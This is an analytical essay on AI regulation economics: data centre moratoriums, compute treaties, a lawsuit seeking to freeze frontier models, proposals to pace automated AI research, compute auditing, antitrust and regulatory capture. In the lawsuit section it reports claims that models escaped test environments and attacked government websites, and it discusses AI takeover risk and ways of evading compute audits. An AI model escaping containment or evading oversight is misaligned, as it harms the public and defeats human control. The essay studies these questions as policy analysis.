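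Other states are at earlier stages. Lawmakers in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, proposed moratoriums in October. In December, Washington State Governor Bob Ferguson backed stricter regulation, while environmental justice groups wanted a halt to construction to protect vulnerable communities. Sundberg (2026) covers both in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*. Two competing Colorado bills died in 2026, but The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026) counted at least 18 municipalities there with their own pauses. Colorado legislators are drafting a moratorium on the largest centres and possible tax incentives for the industry.

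Most supporters of limits on data centres have local reasons. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and neighbours complain about noise and higher utility bills. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) describes these complaints merging with a wider backlash against AI. Bernard counted almost 400 new data centre bills in twelve months. Only 11% of the bills for the 2026 sessions offered new or larger incentives to build, compared with 32% in his previous count. He tracks the bills for an environmental justice network, which has an interest in the subject, but his figures come from the bills themselves.

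Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would stop new construction until Congress had enacted safeguards. Their reasons include AI safety, jobs and the environment. Congress has not passed the bill.

A state moratorium barely limits the industry, because developers can build in the next state, losing only time and perhaps a better site. A national one would come closer to the worked example, since owners of existing data centres would hold the only capacity and could charge more for it. Even so, Amazon, Google and Microsoft might not welcome it, because their heavy spending on expansion suggests that they expect to earn more from growth than from scarcity. Anthropic would probably suffer more, because it has committed to pay for a great deal of capacity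 that it does not have yet.

These moratoriums would do little for AI safety in their present form. Companies can train dangerous models in existing data centres, and owners can raise the output of those centres by installing better chips. Turner Lee and West (2026) also object, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, that a pause does not hold the companies accountable. A moratorium could still help if legislators lifted it in return for safety rules, as the Sanders bill intends. A governor who lifts one in return for lower electricity bills has no reason to ask about dangerous models. But the moratoriums have shown that a cap can pass without the industry's support when enough voters live near what it restricts.

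### A treaty to limit computing power

Some researchers want a limit that no developer could avoid by moving to another country. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ceiling on the computing power used to train any one model, which would fall as training methods improved. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. In November 2025 the institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The treaty would also require owners of large groups of chips to keep them in monitored facilities.

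Such a treaty would limit developing new models more than selling existing ones. If developers could keep selling their existing models, those models would work like production rights. A model might then stay on sale for years instead of months, with no better one to replace it. The companies with the best models when the treaty took effect would keep their lead, and newcomers could never legally match them.

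The Montreal Protocol is a somewhat encouraging precedent. It covered an industry with few producers, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. Advanced chips also come from very few companies, so inspectors would have somewhere to start. But the estimated scale of chip smuggling into China shows that many chips can escape even a powerful government's sales controls.

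The larger obstacle is that AI developers have no substitute to sell. DuPont could sell compound 134a in place of the CFC it gave up, but investors in an AI company are paying for future models, and a cap would take away most of what they bought. Governments also want advanced AI for their armies and intelligence services, and they had no such interest in CFCs. A treaty would therefore need either a shared fear of AI as strong as the fear of a thinning ozone layer, or a safe substitute that developers could sell.

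### The lawsuit to stop more capable models

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to impose a limit that no legislature had passed. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two requests the nonprofits made in a suit against AI companies. The first would bar the companies from developing or releasing any system more capable than the best they had when the suit began. The second would stop them from letting AI systems carry out or direct research into more capable systems on their own.

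The lawsuit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report, says the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, pointing to models that escaped test environments and attacked government websites. They quote the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, which matters because a private plaintiff can use this law only after losing money or property.

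Even a judge who sympathised with the plaintiffs would face hard questions, such as how to measure whether one model is more capable than another, and whether a state court should decide the pace of a national industry. The suit is probably more likely to draw attention and force companies to disclose documents than to stop development.

If the court granted the order, the companies could keep selling their current models, so their revenue would not fall immediately. Because the order would bind all five, none could use the pause to overtake another. But it would not bind Chinese developers or American companies the plaintiffs did not name, so both could keep improving their models until they caught up.

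Florida has instead sought limits on a single company. In September it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, in a case it had brought in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". One would expect this reply from a company that fears a cap on itself alone, like the one on Wells Fargo, more than a limit shared with its competitors. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking courts to bar self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they share human values.

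### Whether open-weight and foreign models remove the quota rent

A cap on American developers' sales would leave customers with substitutes, including Chinese and open-weight models. In the earlier example, suppose such a model also costs $20 to run and customers value it at $10 less per unit than the best capped model. Nobody would pay more than $30 for the capped model. The capped developers would still sell their 60 units, but their quota rent would fall from $1,200 to $600, and customers would buy another 10 units of the substitute. If the substitute were just as good, the rent would be zero. If customers valued it at least $20 less per unit, the rent would stay at $1,200.

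The rent therefore depends on how far the capped developers stay ahead. A limit on sales might preserve it if they could keep improving their models. A freeze on capability, like the one in the lawsuit, would remove it once others caught up.

A cap on computing power works differently, because open-weight models need chips as much as any others. If the world's data centres stopped growing, free models would not add capacity, and the extra profit from scarcity would go to whoever owned the chips or had leased them at old prices. Anthropic already pays such a premium for its short-term supply. A limit in the United States alone would send customers to data centres abroad, though export controls on chips would slow this shift.

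The table shows how much substitutes affect real revenue. It assumes that a rule cuts every developer's sales by 10%, that Anthropic keeps its market share, and that each dollar of sales at current prices costs Anthropic 15 cents to serve.

| Fall in purchases when prices rise 1% | Price increase after the cap | Change in Anthropic's profit per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23% | +$2.1 billion |
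| 1% | 11% | +$255 million |
| 2% | 5.4% | −$620 million |
| Customers accept no increase | None | −$1.45 billion |

Anthropic would break even if prices rose by about 9.4%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how customers would react market-wide, though they already seem to switch easily between developers. If they could switch just as easily to models outside the cap, the last row of the table would be the best guide. The calculation also leaves out growth. A company whose revenue rose 47% in a quarter would lose far more from a fixed ceiling than from a single 10% cut, unless prices rose enough to compensate.

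Substitutes weaken the safety case for a cap and reduce the industry's profits. Anyone who switches from a capped American model to an open-weight one is no longer covered by the developer's screening programs, because whoever runs an open-weight model can remove them. A cap that pushed a tenth of sales to open-weight models could increase the risk of misuse even though the regulated companies would sell fewer answers.

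## Slowing research while leaving sales alone

A pacing requirement slows only the research behind a developer's next model, so the company can keep selling the models it already has, whereas a cap on output cuts its income immediately.

The idea drew wide attention on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, later counted more than 1,300 signatures. It found support for the letter's claim that companies are close to automating their own research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and in a simple forecast from METR, over 99% of research tasks are automated by 2032. The evidence that automation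 already speeds up progress was mixed, since Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

The letter didn't say how to slow the research. Some later proposals would limit the chips a company may use for research, others would make the company wait before it uses a new model in its research, and a few would stop development once models reach a given level of ability.

### Moving chips from research to customers

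The most detailed plan for limiting chips comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, followed by a limit on research that makes models more capable.

The company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip and who started the job. It would sort the jobs by purpose and convert hours on different chips into one common unit. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish each purpose's share of the total, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An independent auditor would check the report. In a longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first add these reports to the safety plan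 that California's SB 53 already requires them to publish, and later move them into financial disclosures, where a false statement carries more liability.

Their example of a company before and after the limit looks like this:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
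| Other research, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The missing percentage points come mostly from customer conversations that the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean count these as capability research too, which brings the totals to 66% and 20%.

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They say a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use that time to set up a stronger regime.

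A rough calculation gives a similar delay. Suppose a company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for the world's capacity to serve models. After one year, 19% of the larger total equals 64% of the old one, so the company can do as much research as it did before the limit. Under a 15% cap, this takes a little over 14 months. A fixed percentage therefore delays research without stopping it, and the delay is less useful if AI systems make each chip-hour of research more productive in the meantime.

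### What happens to revenue

If every developer made the shift in the example, the industry could serve 2.7 times as many requests. The example's starting point is realistic for Anthropic, which spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At 15 cents per dollar of revenue, serving customers would have taken about $2.6 billion of that, or 26%.

Revenue from the extra capacity depends on how many customers want it and at what price. The table applies the example's proportions to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, assuming that Anthropic keeps its market share and that research chips serve customers as well as its other chips do.

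| Rise in purchases when prices fall 1% | Price cut needed to sell everything | Anthropic's revenue per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | $6.3 billion |
| 1% | 63% | $17 billion |
| 2% | 39% | $28 billion |
| Enough customers already waiting at today's price | None | $46 billion |

The company has to pay for the chips either way, so most of any extra revenue would be profit. The first row is unlikely, because a developer would rather leave chips idle or lend them to its safety researchers than sell at such a price. Larsen and Dean's cap allows that, but an earlier plan from the same group, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, does not. Written the week after the open letter, it suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. A developer with too few customers could meet the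 70% only by cutting prices or giving up chips. A cap on research is therefore safer for revenue than a minimum for sales, although both free the same chips.

Customers would need time to use all the extra capacity. If demand keeps growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand will grow about 2.9-fold relative to supply each year. Customers would then absorb the 2.7-fold increase in about 11 months without a price cut. With Epoch AI's higher November estimate for agents, a 4.6-fold increase in supply, this would take about 15 months. A cap that tightened in steps over a year would release chips roughly as fast as customers could use them. Anthropic would also save money immediately, since it could stop buying some of its expensive short-term compute.

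However, demand may not keep growing tenfold if models stop improving. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its recent models. Some buyers switched from older or rival models and would presumably have kept paying for AI anyway, but others found a use for it that no earlier model could handle. A pacing rule postpones the second group's spending.

Investors have more at stake in the income from models that don't exist yet. A funding round before Anthropic's listing valued the company at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American. If $900 billion of that came from future models and a pacing rule delayed all of their profits by a year, investors would lose about $82 billion at an interest rate of 10%, or $150 billion at 20%, which is more usual for a risky company. The extra sales in the last two rows of the table would bring in about $43 billion and $115 billion over the same year.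 A company could therefore gain from a pacing rule, whereas it could gain from a disclosure rule only if that rule had a large effect on competitors. The estimate doesn't hold if the future profits go to a foreign competitor instead of arriving late.

### Waiting before a new model does research

Amodei proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has begun a trial with a shorter wait, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. The company's researchers have to wait two weeks before they use a new leading model to develop more capable ones, though safety and security staff can work with it at once.

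The length of the delay depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If researchers work k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, waiting D days to use it delays the next model by D × (1 − 1/k) days, because on each day they wait they do only 1/k of the work they would have done with the new model.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
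|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule is therefore a small burden as long as humans do most of the research, and a larger one as AI takes over. Someone who doubts that AI will soon automate research should expect almost no burden. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for a stricter version, in which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. With a new generation every six months, researchers would always work with a model at least one generation old.

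This kind of wait doesn't delay sales of the new model. It may speed them up, because a company that can't yet use its best model for its own research has more reason to sell it. The public and outside researchers would then see a model before the company used it to help design its successor.

Besides starting the trial, Anthropic on November 30 postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to protect the model against theft and improve its behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It also moved more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security. In the earlier example, in which a new model adds $18.5 million a day, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $780 million if no rival waited. But OpenAI had told a Florida court that it had also paused training its most capable models, so the loss could be much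 smaller.

Some measures in the same package do affect sales. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, and Parekh adds that the pause lasts until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Blocking deployment is a release rule, so it carries the costs of a delayed launch.

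These steps go beyond Anthropic's position in June, when it favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries agreed to stop too (Fortune, 2026). The profit formula predicted that no developer would slow down alone. Anthropic did, but its unconditional slowdown is small, because its 14-day wait is at most a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require of everyone.

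### Limits tied to ability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would rise over time.

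Such a limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word in a text, and its perplexity is low when it gives high probabilities to the words that actually follow. If the model always gave the right word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four words. Perplexity suits a rule because anyone with the model and a test text can calculate it.

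Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research, and so potentially more dangerous, without improving its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text.

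The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow. The measurement problem applies here too, though evaluators inside the companies could use many tests instead of one number. Officials would have time to choose the tests, since most of the bill's provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment.

The Institute for Progress proposes defining in advance which kinds and levels of automated research would create severe risks, without imposing a limit yet. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or doing safety research. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can accept the same thresholds, because the rule would not burden companies unless a threshold was passed. Progress under such a rule might still be much faster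 than today's. The proposal's weakness is that the thresholds don't exist, and the institute concedes that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure the risks. Most of its 23 recommendations are therefore preparation, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and a data centre designed so that every use of its chips can be verified.

### California's plan

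California may be the first government to consider such a limit seriously. On November 18, Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations from a review he had ordered in September. They include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, alongside mandatory testing during training and an emergency shutdown power, according to the press release, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The advisers included the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised quick action, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

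State senator Josh Becker then introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which resembles the AI Futures Project's plan. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the bill would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports of how much of their computing power goes to research, to answering customers and to work that reduces risks. Developers would also face a limit on the computing power they spend on making their models more capable. The state's emergency office could tighten the limits, delay the internal use of models that automate research, or require a minimum share for reducing risks, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options. Attorney General Rob Bonta and Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, sponsor the bill.

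Lawmakers introduced a separate package on December 7 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium also leaves current sales alone, but it gives companies no research allowance, so it would delay future income much longer.

These proposals are a marked change for a governor who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the much lighter SB 53 a year later. But an outgoing governor risks little by making recommendations. Becker's bill has not yet had a hearing, and the earlier bills lost their strictest clauses late in the process.

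### Whether a shared limit would win support

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Amodei's first essay on the subject within hours of its publication on September 12, according to Parekh. The economics help explain their support. Each developer uses most of its computing power for research partly because the others do. If they all cut back together, nobody loses customers to a better model, each model stays on sale for longer, and the chips freed from research start earning money. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and his company sells more chips when developers race.

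Support for a principle doesn't bind anyone, though, and the detailed plan was less well received. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the company's proposals. Who gains depends on the details, since the designs affect the ranking of companies quite differently.

| Proposal | What it limits | Effect on the leader's advantage |
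|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean | Share of chips that goes to capability research | Preserves it, and weakens laboratories with few customers |
| Amodei | Use of a new model in research | Shrinks it, if followers with weaker models don't have to wait |
| OpenAI's leaders | Ability, until safeguards are adequate | Shrinks it, because followers can catch up to the limit |
| SAFE AI Act | Speed of capability growth | Depends on whether officials measure growth from each company's own last model or from the industry's best |
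| Becker's bill | Share of chips, and internal use of new models | Preserves it in part, depending on what officials order |
| Institute for Progress | Automated research above a threshold | None until a company reaches the threshold |

A percentage cap is hardest on newcomers. Suppose a large developer has a million chips and uses 64% of them for research, while a new laboratory has 100,000 and uses 90%. The large developer then does about seven times as much research. If both have to cut research to 19% of their chips, it does ten times as much. The large developer can also sell the capacity it has freed, whereas the newcomer has 71,000 idle chips and perhaps no product. Exempting smaller laboratories would remove the problem but let them catch up without limit, and a small laboratory can be dangerous too.

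Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is weakened by the plan's scope, which covers only companies at or near the frontier and so gives start-ups no new duties. The waiting period would also fall most heavily on whoever has the best model. But Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside it, which would handicap Chinese competitors and make a slowdown at home safer for Anthropic's profits. The charge better fits a percentage cap, which Amodei hasn't proposed.

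Other sceptics think the warnings are marketing. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a conditional pause in June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Amodei answers that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and it did refuse Chinese-owned customers before any law required it. Some safety campaigners make the opposite complaint. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement on the day its shares began trading, and that former staff accuse the company of bringing it closer.

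Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the six-week delay, having fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. If buyers were paying mainly for the next model, the delay should have lowered the price slightly. But the announcement came with a promise of better security, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. One morning's trading can't show how much each of these affected the price. It also doesn't show how investors would react to a 15% cap, which would delay the next models by far more than six weeks.

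### Rivals abroad

A domestic rule does not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, and Amodei, by Parekh's account, puts it at six to twelve at most. If new models double the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set American developers back another 45 days with each generation. A six-month lead would be gone after four generations, or about two and a half years, if Chinese progress didn't depend on American models at all.

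Chinese companies train on the answers of American models and use American research methods, so slowing the American frontier would slow them too. For that reason, the AI Futures Project expects that China would need about a year to catch up even if American developers stopped completely. It also says that American companies could not currently protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race ahead, China may obtain a more advanced model soon after it is built. Developers could use the slowdown to improve security, and the United States could speed up again if its lead became too small. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on officials noticing the shrinking lead in time, because a country that has fallen behind can't recover its lead by changing the law.

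These dates also limit how much a domestic rule can improve safety. It might gain a year, by the group's own estimate, while an agreement with China could gain several years or even decades. Such an agreement needs better proof of compliance than an American regulator would require from an American company.

### Hidden research and the auditor

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every pacing rule needs verified reports on compute, including rules that never mention compute. To check a 60-day wait, for instance, an auditor has to know that the new model isn't running on chips the auditor can't see. The auditor also has to confirm that researchers aren't using the public version or a competitor's model to do the same work.

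Dean and Larsen worry most about research on someone else's chips and about capability research that a company labels as something else. Mislabeling doesn't require lying, since much safety research also makes models more useful and staff will tend to choose the convenient label. They conclude that their basic method would not withstand the pressure of a binding limit. They think that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company under a 15% cap might use 21% on research, two-fifths more than the law allows.

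Cloud providers' records could narrow the gap. These companies own much of the industry's computing power and can see when a customer's chips are busy and how the chips communicate. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that providers could probably detect a developer splitting a large job into smaller ones to stay below a legal threshold.

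The AI Futures Project has a simpler idea for safety research. A company could label whatever it liked as safety research, but it would have to publish the results and most of the code. Competitors would then share the benefit of any disguised capability research, so the company would have little reason to do it. But researchers might avoid studying the company's newest methods, which most need it, for fear of giving them away.

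Lifland also warns against delaying only the training of new models. If researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, the unused improvements pile up, and the first model afterward could be a sudden large jump. Thieves could also steal the improvements. The same objection applies to Anthropic's six-week postponement, though the company moved some of its researchers to safety work at the same time. A cap on research chips avoids most of the problem because it slows the experiments that produce better methods.

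### The antitrust dispute

An agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal even if it makes everyone safer. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement. Their grievance is plausible because they would wait longer for better models while still paying for the old ones.

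Their legal case looks harder, because American antitrust law requires proof of an agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public don't prove one. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would benefit them. That protection doesn't cover a private pact to hold back research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for agreeing to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and they settled by accepting a court order against such agreements.

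Before the suit, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Caution about an exemption makes sense because a joint delay keeps old models on sale longer, and judges could struggle to tell a safety measure from an ordinary cartel.

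The proposals differ in how much antitrust protection they need. OpenAI's limits need it most because they depend on an agreement between developers. A statute like the SAFE AI Act or Becker's bill needs no agreement because it binds each company separately, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a decision by one company. Voluntary compute reports carry some risk, because a report every two weeks would also tell each developer how much capacity its rivals had set aside for customers, which a cartel would want to know. Guidance from regulators could deal with this by letting the auditor see the full figures while the public sees only the share that goes to research.

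## How companies shape the rules they accept

Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to limit their own business, but they can still ask a legislature for a rule. A company that asks can also suggest wording that protects its income. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

### Why regulation can end up helping an industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, and that it is usually "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. A government can give companies subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products and fix prices, and an industry can offer politicians votes and money in return.

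Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States with more trucks on farms allowed heavier loads. So did states whose railways mostly carried freight over long distances, where trucks posed little threat to them.

Customers usually lose contests over rules because each has little at stake. If a rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies, each company gains $200 million and can afford plenty of lobbyists, while each customer loses $10 and may not notice. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the technology laws meant to constrain them. He would therefore leave most new technology to general law, such as the law on fraud and accidental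 harm. That wouldn't remove the industry's influence, because companies can also use it to block laws.

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, the economist who studied the 1962 drug law, corrected Stigler by arguing that regulators also answer to voters, so they stop before the industry gets everything it wants. In the earlier example of a cap on output, competing firms sell 80 units at $20 and would earn the most at $60. If an official sets the price instead, raising it from $20 to $21 gives the firms $79 and costs customers about $80, so an official who favours the firms even slightly will do it. Raising it from $59 to $60 gives the firms only $1 and costs customers $40.50. An official who counts a dollar of profit as worth two dollars to customers would therefore stop at about $47, and even one who counts it as worth ten would stop at about $58.

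Peltzman's theory predicts that companies will get less favorable rules when more voters are paying attention. It also implies that a rule can make real concessions to the public and still favor the industry more than it should.

In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how two groups can support the same law for different reasons. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and faced no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers profited from them, without the two groups ever having to meet.

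Problems often arise from the details of a rule, as with the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. Environmentalists wanted less sulphur in the air, while eastern mining interests wanted to protect their high-sulphur coal from competition with cleaner western coal. Congress required new power plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned, so a plant could no longer comply just by buying cleaner coal, which was often cheaper. The rule reduced pollution, but at a higher cost than necessary.

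Safety campaigners and AI companies can form a similar alliance, and a rule they both support may still reduce risk. Clauses the campaigners didn't ask for deserve the most suspicion.

### What would count as evidence of capture

A rule that suits a company doesn't prove regulatory capture, because a sensible rule may also suit the company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in 2014. Under their standard, an investigator has to explain what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from that towards what the industry wanted and that the industry intended and caused the move.

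New York's RAISE Act meets part of this standard. It lost its mandatory outside evaluation after trade groups fought it. But whether the public lost much depends on how well the evaluators would have worked, and the Gujarat results are a reason to doubt they would have worked well if companies had chosen and paid them.

Cases where a company's principles cost it money are also useful evidence, such as Anthropic's decision to turn away Chinese-owned customers. OpenAI's retreat from licensing between 2023 and 2026 fits self-interest, though OpenAI may also have changed its mind about what works.

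Draft legislation provides better evidence than speeches do. Anyone can compare a company's text, clause by clause, with bills that it didn't write.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of all American cigarettes when it began to support regulation by the FDA around 2000. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco, so regulation needed a new law. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group, negotiated with the company over a bill, and Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009.

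In 2005, tobacco researchers Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone examined Philip Morris's internal documents and found that the company hoped regulation would repair its public image and improve its position in lawsuits. It could then present itself as a responsible maker of a risky product that adults chose to use.

Philip Morris's rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill that became the 2009 Tobacco Control Act, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law restricted advertising, which a smaller brand needs more than a famous one. It also required the FDA's permission for new products unless they were substantially equivalent to a product on sale in February 2007. Reynolds and Lorillard sued over the advertising limits within weeks, but Philip Morris did not join them.

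The rule helped Philip Morris less than its rivals feared. Its share of the cigarette market was slightly lower fifteen years later. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, which gave Philip Morris a stronger competitor, and new companies took some of its customers with electronic cigarettes. As with the GDPR, the evidence that big companies gained from the rule is weaker than the theory suggests.

The health groups won the FDA a power that threatened the whole industry. The law forbids the agency to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, but lets it order a reduction to almost any other level. Nicotine keeps smokers buying, so a large cut would limit sales much as a cap would. When the FDA announced in July 2017 that it planned to make cigarettes minimally addictive or non-addictive, shares in Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, closed almost 10% lower. Altria argued against the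 plan, and cigarette makers warned that a drastic cut would amount to prohibition and send smokers to illegal sellers, a risk the FDA also had to take seriously.

The FDA did not propose a limit until January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The proposal would cap nicotine in cigarettes at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, 96% below the average of about 17. The agency estimated that this would prevent 4.3 million deaths by 2100. The public comment period closed in September 2025, and a final rule would take effect two years after publication. The limit therefore could not take effect before late 2027, more than eighteen years after the law that allowed it.

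Changes of government and industry resistance each account for some of the delay. Philip Morris had accepted a law that gave its regulator a strong power on paper, and Altria then resisted the use of that power. But the FDA could not have proposed the limit without the law. An AI bill that gives officials a power they rarely use may also be worth passing, provided that nobody assumes the companies that supported the bill will support using that power.

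### What researchers have found about AI companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. This differs from the "Marlboro Monopoly" worry, in which the leading company wants a strict rule. The table shows how many interviews mentioned each way companies influence policy.

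| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or deciding which problems get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts measure how common a belief was among a small group of specialists, not how often a channel changed a law or by how much. They also predate the bills of 2025 and 2026.

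In a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were attempts to control the story, above all by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and attempts to get around laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

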